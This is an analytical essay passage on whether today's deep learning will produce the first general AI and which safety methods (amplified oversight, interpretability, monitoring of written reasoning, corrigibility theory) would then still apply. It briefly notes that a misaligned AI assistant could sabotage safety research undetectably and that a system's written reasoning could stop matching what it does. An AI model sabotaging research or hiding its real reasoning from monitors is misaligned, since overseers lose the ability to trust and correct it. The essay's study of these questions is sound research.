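Byrnes takes GPT-4's training as about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, so the training run he has in mind, at a thousandth of that, would take about 2 × 10²². A reply to *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that 3 × 10²³ calculations, perhaps as many as a human brain does in a lifetime, cost about $200,000. At that price, Byrnes's run would cost about $13,000. He expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford it.

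Money is still an advantage when training is cheap. OpenAI's research spending in 2025 would pay for about 1.4 million such runs, so a rich laboratory could try many more ideas than a small group. Its money would be wasted only if it didn't try the right kind of idea, or if the main difficulty were thinking of one.

The obvious objection is that if such a profitable method existed, somebody would have found it. Byrnes admits that it is rare, in very profitable fields, for a sudden breakthrough to come many years after it was possible, but he gives some examples, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points out that a simple idea can be hard to find. Mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize, yet the proof may turn out to be elegant.

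Byrnes expects little work to separate an obscure method from superintelligence because of how a brain-like system would learn. It would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess and Go. Getting it to human level would be difficult, but the methods that achieved this would also take it further. Language models, by contrast, get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but leaves it unclear how they could go beyond what people know.

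A reply in the comments disputes nearly every step. The commenter argues that the first version of a new method will probably be inefficient, so it will work first on a very large cluster of chips. Someone with far more computing power will have used an early version to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. People will also combine the early version with language models, which would make progress smoother. The commenter adds that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress, since the core of modern language models could be explained in about thirty pages, yet they took many years of work.

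AlphaZero supports Byrnes's argument less than it seems to. The commenter estimates that reaching a strongly superhuman level at Go takes roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing power as reaching a skilled human level. A small group might be able to afford the skilled version but not the superhuman one.

A small group could have missed the value of other improvements besides the transformer, which brings only small gains at small scale. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure each one's contribution, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary from the same group at MIT, attributes most of the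 improvement to innovations whose benefit grows with computing power.

Byrnes replied to this kind of evidence in a note he added to his post in July 2026. He thinks the long series of improvements reflects language models' dependence on data and computing power, which a brain-like method wouldn't share. Nobody has built such a method, so there is no way to check this.

Judging the resource argument requires comparing how long the new method would take to become superintelligent with how long large laboratories would take to copy it. Byrnes expects the method to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in zero to two years. The leading companies needed about five months to copy reasoning models, and DeepMind needed years to commit to language models. If the new method takes two years and the small group publishes its work, as Byrnes says most researchers on alternatives now do,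 a large laboratory could copy it and finish first. If it takes a few weeks, nobody else will have time to react. The approach with the most resources today loses in both cases, but a poorly funded organisation beats the rich ones only in the second.

His shortest estimates need more support than he gives them. In all four historical contests, people built something that partly worked long before the contest was decided, and rivals or investors could have noticed it. Even the Wrights spent three years flying gliders before their first powered flight.

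### When the leading approach invents its successor

Language models might also find their own replacement. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) reluctantly concludes that there is a more than 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which builds AI systems, so he knows a lot about them and also has a stake in the answer.

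A system that can build a successor may only be able to build a slightly better language model. To replace its own approach, it would have to find an idea that its designers had missed. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that a language model might invent a way to keep learning after release, "because it's a researcher". But he doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks it will be too hard for language models to leave their own paradigm. Byrnes expects them to help human researchers, as search engines and programming tools already do, but not to discover the new approach themselves.

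If a language model makes the first general AI, an investor could reasonably say that language models won, because their money, chips and abilities produced the result. A safety researcher who wants to know what the first general AI will be like has to look at the successor itself. By the standard proposed earlier, current deep learning wins only if the successor is a large network that learns by gradient descent, regardless of who had the idea or whether money invested in deep learning funded the work.

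It is also possible that the inventor was already general AI. A language model that can do original AI research may be able to do most other intellectual work, in which case it, rather than its successor, would be the first general AI. But computers can run many of the experiments in AI research and score the results, so a system could excel at this research and still be unable to manage a company or learn an unfamiliar job over several months. Such a system would not be general AI, and the system it invented could be the first.

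These cases can make a large difference to a forecast. Suppose there is a 50% chance that language models become general AI themselves, a 30% chance that they first invent something different that does, and a 20% chance that people get there by another approach. Then there is an 80% chance that the resources behind language models lead to general AI, but only a 50% chance that the first general AI is a language model.

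## Which assumptions about future AI the argument supports

Even the 50% may be too high for a safety researcher deciding what to study, because a language model that becomes general AI could lack the feature of today's models that the researcher's work relies on.

Cottier and Shah's map of disagreements, in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, covers this problem in a box labelled "ML scales to AGI?", meaning whether current machine learning (ML) techniques can reach general AI without fundamental changes. Researchers who think so have a reason to do safety work on current systems. Those who aren't confident enough to commit to this view can choose foundational research, which tries to clarify basic concepts such as what it means for a system to have a goal. Cottier and Shah care more about whether today's safety work will be relevant to the most dangerous systems than about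 what counts as a new paradigm.

Gauthier's "paradigmatic gap", described in *Conceptual issues in AI safety*, could make that work irrelevant in two ways. A new technology may remove the problem, as cars did with horse manure. Or the problem may remain while the old solutions stop working. Cars still run people over, as horses did, but the measures that prevented collisions with runaway horses look nothing like airbags and stop lights. Gauthier expected most of the nine working assumptions he listed to be obsolete within decades. He wanted researchers to choose questions and solutions that would hold up whether or not a given assumption survived.

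People sometimes use the resource argument to dismiss this worry. The forum post *Thoughts on the Feasibility of Prosaic AGI Alignment?*, written after the release of GPT-3, assumes that scaling will keep working and that the best-funded laboratories will adopt it. It concludes that general AI will most likely be a scaled-up version of existing systems. One commenter puts the chance at 80%, partly because GPT-3 made it almost certain that people would push the approach as far as it could go. Resources do make it likely that somebody will find the approach's limit, but that limit could fall short of general AI.

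### Developers will use current deep learning

This assumption is the conclusion of the resource argument, applied to today's best-resourced approach. It depends on premises 3 and 4, that the approach is viable and that its lead will last, and on some agreement about what counts as current deep learning. In the invented example where the leading approach had a 50% chance of being viable, it had a 78% chance of being first if general AI arrived within ten years.

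Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), similarly assumes that the current paradigm will stay dominant for the foreseeable future, partly because it already has more money and expertise behind it. While the paradigm keeps improving, companies also have less reason to invest in alternatives, which are riskier, take longer to pay off and could make their existing equipment worthless. But DeepMind acknowledges that the more expensive it becomes to train the largest models, the more a company could gain by finding a cheaper approach.

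DeepMind defines the paradigm broadly, as learning and search that use growing amounts of computing power and data, with better algorithms to make them more efficient. Its two examples of approaches outside the paradigm are emulated people and systems that hardly learn. LeCun's world models and Silver's trial-and-error agents are both inside it.

Barnett's Metaculus question about deep learning is similarly broad. In mid-November 2024 its median answer was still 95%, and the mean was 85.1%. The more confident half of the forecasters must have averaged between 95% and 100%, so the other half averaged only about 70% to 75%. These forecasts also predate most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026.

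This forecast is too broad to help a researcher choose between chatbots and other kinds of deep learning, but it does count against approaches that use no deep learning. A newer forecast also counts against one of those approaches, whole brain emulation. In October 2026, 92 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 0.5% chance that mind uploading, which is close to whole brain emulation, would happen before general AI.

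### Today's safety methods will carry over

A safety method carries over in this way only if the leading approach wins and still has the feature the method relies on. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading approach has a 78% chance of winning and that, if it wins, there is a 60% chance its systems will still write out their reasoning in words people can read. The chance of both is 0.78 × 0.60, or about 47%. So a researcher who monitors written reasoning can accept the resource argument and still have a less than even chance of working on the right kind of system.

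The 60% estimate has to apply only to cases where the leading approach wins. If it already allowed for another approach winning, the calculation would count that possibility twice.

Methods differ in how much they need from future systems. One of DeepMind's main proposals is *amplified oversight*, in which AI helps people judge whether a system's actions are good, and developers use the judgements to train it. That needs only a system that learns from feedback. With invented survival chances, the three kinds of method compare like this:

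| Safety method | What has to survive | Chance that it survives if the leading approach wins | Chance that both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified oversight | Systems learn from judgements of their actions | 95% | 74% |
| Study of a network's internal activity | Networks stay similar enough for the tools to work | 80% | 62% |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Systems reason in readable words | 60% | 47% |

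A rival's systems might have the right feature too. If there is a 20% chance that a winning rival would reason in readable words, the total for the last row rises from 47% to about 51%. However, the method could stop working even if the feature survives, for example because the written reasoning no longer matches what the system is doing. If there is an even chance of that, the total falls to about 26%. The resource argument can't be used to estimate that chance, which depends on how well the method works on much more capable systems.

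*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers two ways its assumption about the paradigm could fail. If current methods stopped improving, much of the research would become less relevant, but the dangerous systems it was meant for would not be built either. If a new paradigm replaced the current one, many of the plans would no longer be appropriate, and DeepMind would have to rethink its approach. The resource argument is about who builds general AI first, so a stall in current methods matters to it mainly as a delay before some other approach succeeds. A long delay would at least give researchers time to study that approach.

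DeepMind also hopes to use AI systems to help make their successors safe, which it calls *bootstrapping*. If that works, today's safety methods may not need to work on a new kind of system, because an AI assistant could develop new ones for it. But the assistant has to be *aligned*, meaning it tries to do what its overseers intend. DeepMind's second line of defence, which limits the harm a misaligned system can do, isn't enough for bootstrapping. A misaligned assistant could sabotage the research, and people might not be able to tell, because original research is hard to check.

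### Computing power is a good guide to timing

The resource argument does not directly support this assumption, because it is about which approach comes first rather than when. Supporting it would also require that computing power is the main constraint on the leading approach, and that forecasters know roughly how much of it general AI needs.

DeepMind's review of past forecasts gives some reason to doubt the second. In 1970 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an intelligent machine in 1993, give or take ten years, based on an estimate of the number of neurons in the brain and the trend towards smaller components. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that affordable hardware would match the brain in the 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's much more detailed 2020 forecast combined brain-based estimates of the computing power required with trends in prices, algorithms and spending. Her median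 date for "transformative AI", with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, was 2052, which she moved to 2040 two years later.

A bad estimate of the computing power that general AI requires causes a smaller forecasting error if computing power grows quickly. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, according to an estimate that DeepMind cites. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so underestimating the requirement by a factor of a thousand makes the forecast only about five years too early. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the same mistake would make the forecast 17 years too early.

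Computing power is therefore a better guide to timing if the leader's resources keep growing fast. Premise 4 doesn't guarantee that growth, because a leader can stay ahead even if no one's budget grows.

The first premise can also fail. Cotra modelled the probability that enough computing power for transformative AI would be attainable by a given date. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, she thinks this probability overstates the chance of transformative AI in 2030, roughly matches it in 2050 and understates it in 2100. This pattern makes sense if people need time to learn how to use the computing power, and if other approaches are more likely to succeed in the long run.

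In October 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. A date that early favours current deep learning, as in the ten-year example.

### A few very large organisations will build it

An approach can have the most resources because thousands of small groups pursue it, even if no large organisation does. To conclude that a few very large organisations will produce general AI first, one must also assume that being first costs more than smaller groups can afford.

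Rising training costs support this premise for now. DeepMind cites an estimate that the cost of training the most advanced systems grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024. If that continued, a company that needed $100 million to train a leading model today would need about $8 billion five years from now.

But large organisations would not have general AI to themselves for long. DeepMind also cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, the same result would take less than 1% of the original computing power after five years. A safety plan that relied on three companies cooperating might work for the first general AI, but not once many other organisations could build one.

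The assumption that a very large organisation will build general AI can hold even if the leading approach loses, because rich organisations can switch approaches. Suppose the leading approach has a 78% chance of winning, and a very large organisation would build general AI in 90% of those cases. If a rival approach wins, the chance that a very large organisation builds it is 50%. The total chance is then about 81%, slightly higher than the 78% chance that the leading approach wins. If Byrnes is right that tens of thousands of groups could afford the winning approach, the 50% figure is too high.

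In October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave an 87% chance that the group behind the first general AI would be part of a for-profit corporation, and an 11% chance that it would be part of a government project. These forecasts don't indicate the group's size, since a for-profit corporation can be a start-up with a dozen employees and a government project could be larger than any company's.

### No deep new insight is needed

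This could mean that nobody needs a deep insight to build general AI, or that nobody needs one to make it safe.

The resource argument gives little support to the claim that general AI can be built with existing methods. A well-funded approach may win because its researchers have the time and equipment to find a missing idea. Suppose the leading approach has a 78% chance of being first, but half of its wins require a discovery as important as the transformer. The chance that it wins without such a discovery is then 39%. Showing that existing methods are enough requires evidence about the methods themselves, such as the results of 2026.

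The argument is irrelevant to whether people need a much deeper understanding of intelligence to build an aligned AI, which has a separate box in Cottier and Shah's diagram. With enough money, a company can make a system more capable without understanding why it works. Someone who thinks alignment requires a much deeper understanding therefore has a reason to choose foundational research even if current machine learning is certain to produce general AI.

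### Christiano's case for "prosaic" AI

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that alignment researchers should focus mostly on *prosaic* general AI, meaning a system that could replicate human behaviour but involved no qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance that people would build one at more than 10%, so his argument doesn't require it to be the most likely outcome.

One of Christiano's reasons is that researchers can start now. Somebody could already write a program that might become a prosaic general AI with enough computing power and adjustment, so researchers have something definite to make safe. They don't know the final design, but he thinks this matters less than it seems. Suppose there are four equally likely designs, and each needs a completely different solution. Researchers who pick one to work on will be right a quarter of the time, so knowing the design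 in advance would make their work at most four times as productive.

He also expects work on prosaic AI to be useful even if people build another kind of general AI, because that AI will probably use many of the same techniques and because a concrete example is a good way to make progress on a vague problem. Gauthier disagrees on this point. Several reviewers of his essay, including someone called Paul, suggested that safety research might still be useful after a change of paradigm. He accepted this for the most philosophical work but was not convinced that it applied to technical work on systems like today's.

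Christiano's argument about timing does not depend on this dispute. Safety work is more urgent if general AI arrives soon, because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem. He guessed that an hour of work would matter about ten times as much if general AI arrived within 15 years. He also thought that general AI was much more likely to be prosaic if it came soon, because there would be less time for new ideas.

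Suppose there is a 20% chance that general AI arrives within 15 years. If it does, the chance that it is prosaic is 60%, and if it arrives later, the chance is only 20%. Overall, the chance that it is prosaic is 28%. But if an hour of work matters ten times as much when general AI arrives within 15 years, prosaic AI accounts for about 49% of that hour's expected importance. Prosaic AI can therefore deserve almost half of the attention even if some other kind is much more likely.

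Christiano's last reason is that failure would be informative. Some researchers thought that nobody could make prosaic AI safe without understanding intelligence much better. He saw no convincing argument for this, but thought that strong evidence for it would be extremely important. Developers would then need to coordinate to avoid a catastrophe and would have a reason to consider a different approach.

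The resource argument can strengthen Christiano's case by raising the estimated probability of prosaic AI well above 10%. It doesn't add to his point about starting now, and his other points don't require prosaic AI to be the most likely outcome.

### Preparing for neglected approaches

Even if the leading approach will probably produce general AI first, an extra researcher may do more good by preparing for a different one. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues raised a version of this issue in *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020) when they asked whether safety research covered the most representative paradigms and could anticipate more powerful systems.

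*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 620 full-time-equivalent technical safety researchers. Suppose that 600 of them prepare for the leading approach, which has a 78% chance of winning, and 20 prepare for all the others. The split and the 78% are invented for illustration. Suppose also that, if an approach wins, having had 1% more people preparing for it does the same amount of good whichever approach it is.

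One more person increases the group of 20 by 5%, but the group of 600 by only about 0.17%. When we multiply these increases by the approaches' chances (22% for the smaller group and 78% for the larger), the extra person is about eight times as valuable in the smaller group. If the researchers could start again, they would do best to divide themselves in proportion to those chances, with about 484 on the leading approach and 136 on the others.

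This assumes that people can prepare for the rivals as effectively as for the leader. Safety researchers can test a language model today but not a system that doesn't exist, and they can hardly prepare for an approach that nobody has thought of. If a 1% increase in the number of people does only a tenth as much good for the rivals, an extra person is slightly more valuable on the leading approach, and the best division is about 603 to 17. Whether too few people work on the rivals therefore depends mostly on how much they could achieve there, which is harder to estimate than how many there are.

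Byrnes thinks there is useful work to do on at least one alternative. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that brain-like AI raises its own alignment problem, which recent progress in AI hasn't solved. He expects such a system to have an explicit reward function, a rule that scores what happens to the system, and to keep learning throughout its life. The choice of reward function would be critical to the system's safety. Developers who tested the system before release could not assume that it would behave the same way a year later, because it would have kept learning.

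Researchers can study reward functions without building the whole system, so this work may be less speculative than "brain-like" makes it sound. Some of it might also help with language models, which now learn from rewards too. Like Christiano's project, a project of this kind can be useful even if its preferred approach doesn't produce general AI first.

### Theory that would apply to any approach

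Foundational research offers another way to deal with the uncertainty, because some questions apply to any intelligent system, whatever it is made of. One example is *corrigibility*. Cottier and Shah describe a corrigible system as one that tries to help its overseer, keeps improving its understanding of what the overseer wants, and makes sure that any systems it creates are also aligned. They ask whether small errors in such a system would tend to correct themselves. A proof that they would under certain conditions would apply to any system that met those conditions, whether it was a neural network or a brain emulation.

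Some researchers think this will take a new mathematical theory of preferences. Others would rather experiment and correct mistakes as they go, which assumes that AI will improve gradually enough to allow for trial and error.

A theory can be so general that engineers can't use it. *Thoughts on the Feasibility of Prosaic AGI Alignment?* says that most existing alignment approaches aren't relevant to prosaic AI, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for theoretical work. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists MIRI with ten researchers on the foundations of agency and says that work ended in 2024. DeepMind leaves foundational research out of its plan because it might take many years, though it could bring greater safety benefits. DeepMind wants measures that developers could use at any time if general AI arrives before 2030.

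Suppose a theory would apply to every approach but has only a 30% chance of being ready in time, while a method for monitoring written reasoning is ready now but has only a 47% chance of applying, as in the earlier example. The theory would have to be about 1.6 times as useful as the method, when each applied, to have the same expected value. If general AI is decades away, the theory is more likely to be ready and today's method is less likely to apply, so the theory could have the higher expected value even if it were less useful.
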